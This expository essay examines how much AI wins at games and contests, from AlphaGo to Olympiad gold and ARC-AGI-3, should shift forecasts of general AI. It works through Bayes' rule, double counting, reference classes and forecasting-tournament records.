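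Lumine 2 still doesn't pass Togelius's test. It had trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, and the expansion it finished shares its world and controls with the original game. Zou reports that controlling the game is no longer the main difficulty, and that most remaining failures come from problems with memory and with learning during play. That agrees with the board-game results. The training alone shouldn't disqualify Lumine 2, since people also bring years of experience to a new game. But to pass, an agent would have to finish many unseen games, not just make progress in them.

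Togelius's argument is also made in reverse, with failure at games taken to show that general ability is far away. NYU Tandon writes that an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. But by November 2026 Togelius was writing, in *Advice for young researchers*, that AI agents were in some senses superhuman at both coding and mathematics. He wrote that in his own field they could turn an idea into a fairly solid but boring paper that would once have been a respectable first publication for a doctoral student. AI could do this even though it still gained almost nothing from 30 rounds of a board game.

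The weakness matters most for forecasts of HLMI, because many jobs involve learning things that nobody has written down. It matters less for forecasts of AI that does research in fields where computers can check the results. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules players have to discover, also tests this ability.

### What to ask after the next victory

When someone claims that a game victory brings general AI closer, a reader can ask what has actually transferred to other work:

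- **The trained system.** Can the same program do anything outside the game without new training? Deep Blue and AlphaGo couldn't. Lumine 2 can play games it has never seen, but a stronger claim would need results from work that isn't a game.
- **The method.** Has anyone used it successfully in another field, and who supplied the rules, the score and the practice there? For AlphaProof, mathematicians and a language model had done much of that work. If the new field has no equivalent of Lean, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon the method will work there.
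- **Only the publicity.** Does the new product share more than a name and a company with the program that won? A hospital considering Watson in 2012 needed results from patients, because the *Jeopardy!* score couldn't tell it whether the advice was safe.

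## How much one game victory should change a forecast

A victory can be evidence about general AI and still justify only a small change in a forecast. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. To use it, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the victory was before it happened.

### Bayes' rule and a win at Go

The rule is simplest when we state it in odds:

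new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% gives odds of 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose that in 2014 someone gives a 30% chance that general AI will arrive by 2040. If it will, AI methods are probably improving fast, so they give a program a 50% chance of beating a top Go professional by the end of 2016. If it won't, they give the program a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.67. When AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, their odds for general AI by 2040 rise from 0.43 to 0.71, which raises the probability from 30% to about 42%.

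The updated forecast depends heavily on how likely the win would have been if general AI were far away. If that chance was 45% instead of 30%, the forecast rises only to 32%. If it was 5%, the forecast rises to 81%. Two people who estimate this chance differently can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same match, so their debate should focus on that estimate.

If 2016 had ended without a win, the forecast should have fallen to about 23%, because that outcome had a 50% chance if general AI was coming soon and a 70% chance if it wasn't, a ratio of 0.71. Before the match, the overall chance of a win was 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30% = 36%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.36 × 42% + 0.64 × 23%, which equals the original 30% apart from rounding.

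The average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, always equals the starting forecast. Yudkowsky named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If the average were higher than the starting 30%, the forecaster would already have reason to raise the forecast before the match. Anyone who would shorten their timelines after a win must therefore lengthen them, at least slightly, if the deadline passes without one.

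Some forecasters do accept this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, participants worried about AI said they would worry less if a certain set of dangerous capabilities did not appear, because AI would have improved for years without gaining them. The 2018 essay *Thoughts on short timelines* was also right in principle to count the lack of breakthroughs after AlphaGo as evidence.

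The rule still allows a forecast to be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Suppose a win is 80% likely and would raise the forecast from 30% to 35%, while failure would cut it to 10%. The forecast will probably rise, but a fall would be four times as large and is a quarter as likely, so the average is still 30%.

### News that was already expected

People often react to a victory as if they had given it no chance beforehand. Bayes' rule puts a limit on how far an expected event can raise a forecast:

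new probability ≤ old probability ÷ probability already given to the event

Someone who sees a 30% chance that general AI is coming soon, and is 95% sure that an AI will win a game, can raise that 30% to at most 31.6% after the win. For someone who gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance on the eve of its match against Lee Sedol, as the crowds on two forecasting sites did, the limit is 46%. Reaching 46% would require AlphaGo to have been certain to win if general AI was coming soon. If its chance of winning was 70% in that case and 63% otherwise, the forecast rises only to 32%.

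The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the same limit to forecasts of an AI catastrophe in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. He had noticed people, himself included, becoming much more worried each time they tried a new AI model, even when they could have predicted the improvement. His explanation is that people can expect something in the abstract without feeling that it is real until they see it. Watching a champion lose to a machine could easily have the same effect.

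How much a result should change a forecast also depends on when the forecaster last checked what AI could do. When AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal revealed little about progress. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The models solved five problems rated 5 to 25, but a Google model had already solved one rated 30 in May. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was rated 50. The score was weak evidence of how much the models had improved, because a modest improvement and a fairly large one would have produced the same score. Epoch AI did see some progress in reliability, because each model had only one attempt at the contest and left no logical gaps in its five proofs.

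The same medal was very surprising relative to forecasts made in 2022. Superforecasters in that year's tournament gave it a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But most of the news came out gradually over the next three years, so someone who had revised their forecast each time had little left to revise in July 2025.

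### Counting one surprise several times

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015, Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. Applying the ratio of 1.67 to each win raises the forecast from 30% to 66%. But the three wins were mostly evidence of the same thing, that DeepMind had found a much better way to play Go.

The correct method is to ask how likely each win was given the earlier ones. Suppose the chance of a win over a professional like Fan Hui was 62.5% if general AI was coming soon and 40% if it wasn't. Suppose also that, after that win, the chance of beating Lee by the end of 2016 was 80% in the first case and 75% in the second. Multiplying the two chances in each case gives the original 50% and 30%, so the ratio for the two wins together is still 1.67. The win over Fan Hui raises the forecast from 30% to 40%, and the win over Lee raises it only to 42%. By 2017 AlphaGo was very likely to beat Ke Jie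 whether general AI was near or not, so that match should have barely changed the forecast.

The 2022 tournament shows how much this can matter with real forecasts. It covered the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. AI did better on all four than most participants expected. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual results.

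| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts | Likelihood ratio favouring the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether the experts or the superforecasters had the better picture of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the reader could multiply the ratios, get about 65, and be more than 98% sure that the experts did. But all four scores rose largely because language models improved. If the reader counts them as one surprise, the ratio is between 2.2 and 3.7, and the reader should be only 68–79% sure. The right level of confidence is probably between these extremes but much closer to the lower one.

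### Ratios chosen after the result

In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee wrote that witch trials treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also treated a good life as proof, because witches were thought to pretend to be virtuous. An observer at any single trial heard only one half of this argument, and it sounded reasonable. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses the case to explain why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

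A forecaster who picks a likelihood ratio after a match can make the same mistake without noticing. Once AlphaGo has won, it is easy to believe that such a program would certainly have appeared if general AI were on the way, and would not have appeared otherwise. The forecaster can believe this without having to say how a loss would have changed the forecast.

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano avoided this in their dispute over whether AI progress is jumpy or smooth. Well before the result, each gave a probability that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, records Christiano's as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. AI did reach that level, which Yudkowsky had considered at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so an observer who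 had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's at least 67%. If AI had failed, and the figures had been exactly 8% and 16%, the observer should have moved only slightly the other way, to 48% for Yudkowsky's view, because both men had expected failure.

The ratio compares only these two views. A third person who had given AI a 50% chance of winning the medal would have assigned the result about three times the probability Yudkowsky did and six times the probability Christiano did. The medal is better evidence that both underestimated AI progress in mathematics than that Yudkowsky was right about sudden jumps.

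### Milestones written off afterwards

The opposite error is to decide after every victory that the game never mattered. A sceptic says that real intelligence is beyond programs while they keep losing, then says that the game didn't need it when one wins. As in the witch trials, every outcome is taken to support the same conclusion, in this case that general AI is far away. If years of failure at Go were a reason to expect a long wait for general AI, success had to be a reason to expect a shorter one.

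This response can be legitimate, because how a program wins is also evidence. For example, Deep Blue's chess-only chips were a good reason to drop the early hope that a winning chess program would reveal the principles of intelligence. A forecaster can allow for this by splitting the win into two outcomes in advance. The table does so for the Go example, starting again from 30%.

| Outcome by the end of 2016 | Chance if general AI is coming soon | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
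|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win by a method that could learn many tasks | 35% | 10% | 3.5 | 60% |
| Win by a method that works only for Go | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 24% |
| No win | 50% | 70% | 0.71 | 23% |

The probabilities of the two kinds of win still add up to 50% and 30%, and the weighted average of the new forecasts is still 30%. But with these numbers, a win by a narrow method lowers the forecast almost as much as no win at all. Someone who wrote down this table in 2014 could fairly have dismissed a Go program that worked like Deep Blue. To dismiss AlphaGo, which learned much of its play, they would have had to explain why it belonged in the second row.

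ARC Prize, which designs tests of general reasoning, did something similar when it released ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games. It said that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model has since scored 99.9% with software that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With simpler software that kept only the model's own notes, the best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize still doesn't call the model AGI, and because it stated that limit in advance, nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its standard after seeing the result.

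ARC Prize also admitted it was wrong to expect, before the launch, that any AI that finished the games would need many more actions than people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards general ability, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Anyone who counted the expected gap in actions as a reason for long timelines should now shorten them a little.

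### What a win is evidence about

Most simply, a win shows how hard the game was. AlphaGo showed that a computer could beat a top Go professional in 2016, but Go's difficulty is very weak evidence of how hard it is to run a hospital. If a win revealed nothing more, the likelihood ratio for general AI would be close to 1.

A win can also show how powerful a method is. This matters for general AI to the extent that the method works outside the game, as parts of AlphaGo's eventually did in mathematics. François Chollet, who created the original ARC test and co-founded ARC Prize, updated his views in this way in December 2024. The test consists of unfamiliar visual puzzles, each with its own rule. OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on it, and then the company's new reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7%. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet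 called this a surprising and important jump in the ability to adapt to new tasks, and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

Chollet was right to change his mind about the method, because almost nothing in the old trend suggested such a score. But he gave no probability or date, and "all intuition" is a broader claim than one test can support. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, so the result showed that the model could solve new puzzles of a familiar kind, but was weaker evidence that it could learn a job from scratch.

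The o3 result also gave evidence of how much a system improves when it has more computing power. With 172 times as much computing, the score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%, which eliminated about half of the remaining errors. If extra computing reliably improves performance on many tasks, forecasts of general AI should depend more on how much companies will spend. A single test can't establish that it does, and 12 points is a small gain for 172 times the computing.

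Finally, a win can change a forecast of general AI by showing how reliable the forecasters are, even if the game has nothing to do with general AI. Suppose experts give general AI a 20% chance of coming soon. A reader thinks there is a 75% chance that the experts judge AI progress soundly and a 25% chance that they habitually expect advances later than they come, in which case the true chance of general AI coming soon is 60%. The reader's own forecast is then 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%.

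Suppose the same experts give a program a 10% chance of winning some game by a certain date, and it wins. The chance of a win was 10% if the experts are sound and, say, 40% if their forecasts are habitually too late. Because the win was four times as likely in the second case, the probability that their forecasts run late rises from 25% to 57%. The forecast of general AI is 20% if the experts are sound and 60% if they run late, so it rises from 30% to 0.43 × 20% + 0.57 × 60%, or about 43%. The win changes the forecast only by reducing trust in the experts, since it gives no information about how to build general AI. If the program had not won, the forecast would have fallen to about 27%.

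Errors in game forecasts are a reason to change general AI forecasts only if the errors in both have a common cause. Both sets of forecasts should come from the same people, or at least from people who reason in the same way. The comparison should also include forecasts that came true, because even when experts are well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. The evidence from Go is thin because only a few specialists expected a long wait, and the Angry Birds forecasts erred in the other direction by predicting success too early.

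The 2022 tournament is a better test of reliability because the organisers fixed the questions in advance. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored it, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. Participants had underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their mistake about AI was not part of a general pessimism about technology. Superforecasters did worse than experts on the four AI results, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

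The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-term questions and their views on long-term risks to humanity. That is a reason not to adopt someone's long-term views just because their short-term forecasts were accurate. Nearly everyone could still share a bias, because a mistake common to all participants wouldn't produce a correlation.

### How Yudkowsky and Hanson read AlphaGo

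Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued about the future of AI for years, drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo. In 2008 they had debated "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could let a small team build such a system. Hanson expected AI to need a great many specialised parts, made by many companies that share or trade them, so that no team would get far ahead.

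In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, posted during the third game against Lee, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that events had followed his model. He wrote that DeepMind had overtaken everyone else with one big insight. As far as he knew, it had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs, and it had used technology similar to that of its earlier Atari player. In the 2008 debate, he had pointed out that AI companies did not trade parts with each other, and Hanson had replied that they would start to as AI improved. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that AI had improved and the companies still did not trade parts.

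Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that small teams often make large advances in a single product. Like most software, a Go program has a narrow range of abilities, so one company's sudden lead in Go was not unusual. General AI would have to do almost every mental task that matters to an economy. Hanson compared that range to the abilities of a whole nation, and nations grow much more steadily than firms because they combine the work of many teams. On this view, AlphaGo's success was about equally likely whether or not foom was possible, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

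The argument resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, emphasised that the program had become stronger by discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing itself. He took this as evidence against Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains. Hanson answered that computers already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists, and none had come close to general AI. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and thought broad abilities would still need complex combinations of them.

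Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had published a probability for a program like AlphaGo before it appeared, so both chose their likelihood ratios afterwards. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, but he argued that the outcome was even further from Hanson's position than from his own. This argument can be valid. If Yudkowsky's model gave such rapid progress a 20% chance and Hanson's gave it 5%, the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of four even though he bet against it. But that factor depends on both probabilities, and Hanson would not have accepted the 5%.

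The likelihood ratio for AlphaGo Zero should probably be somewhat above 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, because a program is more likely to do better without human knowledge if that knowledge matters less. Hanson was right that Go is a weak test of the claim, since its rules are simple and a program can generate all the experience it needs. The 2025 Olympiad results are mixed evidence. Language models solved the problems without a specialised proof system, which fits Yudkowsky's view that simple methods can achieve a lot. But two companies reached the same score in the same month, which fits Hanson's view that no team gets far ahead.

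Both men said what later evidence would count. Hanson asked for a dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI produce unusually large and general advances. Yudkowsky suggested that if Hanson's side now relied on the real world being much harder to learn than Go, it should write that assumption down and watch for signs that it was false. Yudkowsky had thought that AI would spend very little time between being much worse than people and being unbeatable. After Lee won the fourth game, he wrote that the period in which a superhuman program still has flaws that people can exploit might be longer than he had thought. An amateur's wins against KataGo seven years later support that correction.

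Their dispute was mainly about how fast and how unevenly AI would improve, and someone could agree with Yudkowsky about AlphaGo while still expecting general AI to be decades away.

### Measuring how much forecasters expect to learn

Argument alone does little to settle such disagreements. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked which future events would change people's minds, and by how much.

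A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that shows how each would change the probability of a final outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 precise questions. They then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and what probability of extinction they would give if it did or didn't happen.

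The study scores each question by its value of information, which is the amount a forecaster expects to learn from the answer:

value of information = P(event) × change in belief if it happens + P(no event) × change in belief if it doesn't

The "change in belief" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A dramatic event scores low if it is very unlikely, and so does a likely event that would change nobody's mind. To compare people who start with different probabilities, McCaslin and colleagues divide the score by the highest possible score, which is the score for learning the final outcome. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

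In the Go example, learning whether the program wins removes an average of only 2.9% of the forecaster's uncertainty. A forecast of 30% has 0.881 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and learning the result reduces this to an average of 0.856 bits. A win makes the forecaster less certain, because it raises the forecast to 42%, which is closer to even odds.

Low scores were normal in the study too. The best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding badly, scored 6.34%, and the second best scored 3.55%. Among popular questions from forecasting sites, the highest score was 0.28%, and a question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14%. For events due by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

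These scores concern extinction, so they can't show how much a game victory should change a forecast of when general AI will arrive. A milestone might be much more informative about one than the other. The study was also small, and the superforecasters spent no more than a minute on each question. Still, the comparison suggests that the Go example may overstate how much a game victory should change a forecast. Its 2.9% would have ranked third among all the questions the superforecasters compared, ahead of several that experts had designed to be informative.

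Researchers could apply the same method to games by asking forecasters, before a match, how likely the AI is to win and what their general AI forecasts would be after a win and after a loss. The method can also detect double counting. If two events tend to happen together, the second should change the forecast less once the first has happened. McCaslin and colleagues gave the superforecasters combinations of four events, some happening and some not, and asked for the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if that combination occurred.

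Nobody yet knows whether people will revise their forecasts as they said they would. The study's first questions resolve in 2030, and the researchers plan to compare the superforecasters' actual revisions with their predicted ones.

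## Whether games, benchmarks or competitions are the better comparison

One victory is usually weak evidence, so forecasters often look at how many similar past cases succeeded, or how soon. Statisticians call such a set of cases a reference class and its success rate a base rate. But every event belongs to many reference classes. General AI would belong to at least two with very different records: machines that match people at a skill, like Deep Blue, and technologies that enthusiasts have promised for decades, like the driverless car.

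### How the choice can decide the answer

In 2025 the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, explained his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The table shows what three possible reference classes imply.

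| Reference class | Record at the end of 2025 | Chance of a solution in 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize problems since the prizes began in 2000 | One solved in 25 years | 18% |
| The same problems since mathematicians first posed them | One solved in roughly 100 years | 5% |
| Hard mathematics tests for AI | Best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 41% in a year | High, but with no obvious figure |

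The two percentages are based on the same chance every year. They also include solutions by anyone, so if the past was a good guide, the chance of a solution involving AI should have been even lower.

Mayland preferred to count from when the problems were first posed. Asked whether AI's progress on mathematics tests was a useful reference class, he said he didn't know. The biggest influence on him was a remark by Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030, while the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20%.

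OpenAI published its solution to one of the problems in September 2026, so Hassabis was nearly right about the date but wrong about the company. The historical reference classes produced poor forecasts because they measured how fast human mathematicians work, and a base rate is useful only while the process that produced it stays roughly the same. Results on the mathematics tests were evidence for the right forecast, but in 2025 nobody could be sure that skill at problems with known answers would extend to one that nobody had solved.

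The question also counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so a proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He will probably be right, even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

### What makes a useful comparison

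Four properties matter most in a class that people want to compare with general AI:

- People who disagree about AI can still agree on whether and when a program succeeded.
- The cases resemble open-ended work, in which nobody supplies the rules or the score.
- The class contains many independent cases.
- Nobody picked the cases because of how they turned out.

It is easy to overestimate how independent benchmark results are. If n results have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty benchmarks provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. The correlation may well be high, because one new language model can raise the scores on many benchmarks at once.

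| Class | Clear outcome | Like open-ended work | Independent cases | Free from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single games, such as chess and Go | Yes | Hardly | About a dozen, several from one company | No. People remember the surprises |
| Sets of unfamiliar games | Yes, if everyone uses the same testing setup | Partly. Players have to learn how each game works | Many games, but one model may improve at most of them together | Mostly, if the games are new and secret |
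| Benchmarks | Yes, but a high score may mean little outside the test | Rarely | Dozens, probably with strong correlations | Partly. Designers favour tasks that current AI fails |
| Human competitions | Yes | Rarely | A few, probably with strong correlations | Partly. People ask about contests that AI might soon win |

Single games are the weakest of these comparisons for forecasting general AI. They have the clearest outcomes, but there are few of them, and most of the forecasts people quote were picked after the results were known. Benchmarks are best for judging forecasters, because organisers have collected many forecasts before the results came in. Sets of unfamiliar games are better for judging AI itself, because they test learning as well as skill.

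### Games against driving and factory work

Some sceptics about near-term general AI think games are a misleading comparison. They accept that doubters were wrong about chess, Go and StarCraft, but argue that the doubters were right about practical work. From about 2017 to 2022, companies made very confident claims about self-driving cars. Cruise, one of the main developers, later shut down. Several companies, including Rethink Robotics, also tried and failed to automate factory work. Anyone who had taken AlphaGo as a sign that driving and factory jobs would soon disappear would have been badly wrong.

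Their opponents reply that sceptics have lost bets on more than games. A former contestant in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, bet that AI would not win a gold medal there before 2027. He lost 20 months before the deadline. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, May 2023) describes a similar bet with Michael Vassar, who doubted that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

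These bets show that AI's successes aren't confined to board games and video games. But a programming contest also has fixed rules, short problems and an exact score, so it is much more like Go than like running a factory. Sceptics can still make the narrower claim that AI does best at tasks that are scored.

The claim that AI produces little of economic value is harder to defend. In a survey for 2025, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, they reached $30.4 billion. One sceptic objects that revenue doesn't show that AI is doing people's jobs, since video games also earn a lot of money. That is a fair point, but the customers include many companies that pay for help with programming work.

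The comparison with driving also mixes dates of capability with dates of adoption. A contest result shows when a machine could do something, while the number of driverless taxis also depends on regulators, factories and the public. Mayland's other forecast shows how slow adoption can be. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and he assumed that this share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, but Mayland suspected that the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and physical barriers.

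High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is defined by what machines can do, so contests are relevant to forecasting it, though they cover few of the necessary tasks. Driving is the better comparison for forecasting when machines will actually take over most jobs. Forecasts for driving tended to be too early, which suggests adding time, whereas forecasts for contests tended to be too late, which suggests subtracting it.

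According to one argument in the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, if computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence that general AI is not imminent, but the fact that they can is only weak evidence that it is. For example, suppose competent chess is certain if general AI is near and 80% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, success then raises a 30% forecast that general AI is near to only 35%, while failure cuts it to zero.

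The argument works for chess because researchers have worked hard on it. It is much weaker for a game such as Angry Birds, which AI might fail at simply because no leading lab has made a serious attempt.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

The largest known errors in forecasting benchmark scores came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, organised in mid-2021. Forecasters at the company Hypermind predicted the best AI scores in June 2022 on two tests, as Planned Obsolescence recounts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected the score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

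Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did. A year later his forecasts were much better. For July 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Superforecasters kept underestimating progress in the contest's second year, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

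The errors look different when the questions cover more than test scores. Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, he found no sign that the crowd had expected AI to progress too fast or too slowly. It underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could easily be chance.

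We can learn little about AI from some of those overestimates. The price of graphics processors, for example, rose because of pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Several questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

The crowd was not very accurate either. On the AI questions, it gave the true answer, on average, about 1.6 times as much probability as someone who treated every answer in the allowed range as equally likely. For all Metaculus questions of this type, the figure was about 4.5. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the AI questions were harder than usual because they had closed more than a year before the answer was known.

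The first 38 results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters, show a similar split. On the four results about AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Even the experts thought AI was so unlikely to win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 that their central estimate of when it would do so was almost certainly years later.

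The same superforecasters and experts overestimated how fast green technology would advance. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Like driverless taxis, these technologies depend on factories, equipment and regulation.

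The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either formula. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. This is better evidence for trend extrapolation than the few game forecasts provide, although the formulas did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

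### When forecasters were about right

Forecasters were most accurate in the survey of predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed. Most of the 421 respondents came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than most experts did.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
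|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 is a human expert's level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The table gives two starting scores where OpenAI's o3 model raised the record while the survey was still open, which made forecasting easier for people who answered late.

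The respondents did worse on effects outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the starting figure was outdated. But even tripling the correct figure, the growth some of the more optimistic respondents suggested, would have given only $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

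People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI is decades away. They differ mainly on how well benchmarks measure progress towards general AI, and accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle that.

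Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the ten forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. She gave each of the five easier tasks an 80% chance of being possible by the end of the year and each of the five harder ones a 20% chance. If her probabilities were right, about five should be possible by then. By 13 August, Planned Obsolescence counted three as achieved, at least in spirit, and a fourth as probably achieved. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

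That score comes from Cotra's own judgment, with help from two AI models. She admits she chose some tasks because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. But people she respected had told her in January that the forecasts were probably too optimistic.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's scores on tests and contests would rise more often than they have overestimated it. The pattern continued in 2026. In a survey that opened on 20 April, the median LEAP expert expected AI to manage software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and 3.1 hours by 8 May.

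The most extreme forecasting errors have been about mathematics. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude model announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

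These records are only partly independent evidence. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and nearly all the misses reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Forecasters also overestimated some things in the Metaculus tournament and the 2025 survey, so underestimation is not universal.

Forecasters' tendency to underestimate benchmark progress also may not last. In his 2023 analysis, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated this progress, but he thought its forecasters had probably already started to correct for it. The evidence supports raising forecasts of next year's test scores if they come from people who don't follow AI closely, but it doesn't support the same correction to forecasts about factories, public opinion or general AI.

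### Contests as forecast targets

Organisers of human competitions write new problems for people every year, so the problems aren't chosen to defeat current AI, as benchmark problems can be. Thousands of human results also show how hard a given score is to achieve. A score of 40% on a new benchmark could be strong or weak, whereas few contestants are known to win gold at the Olympiad.

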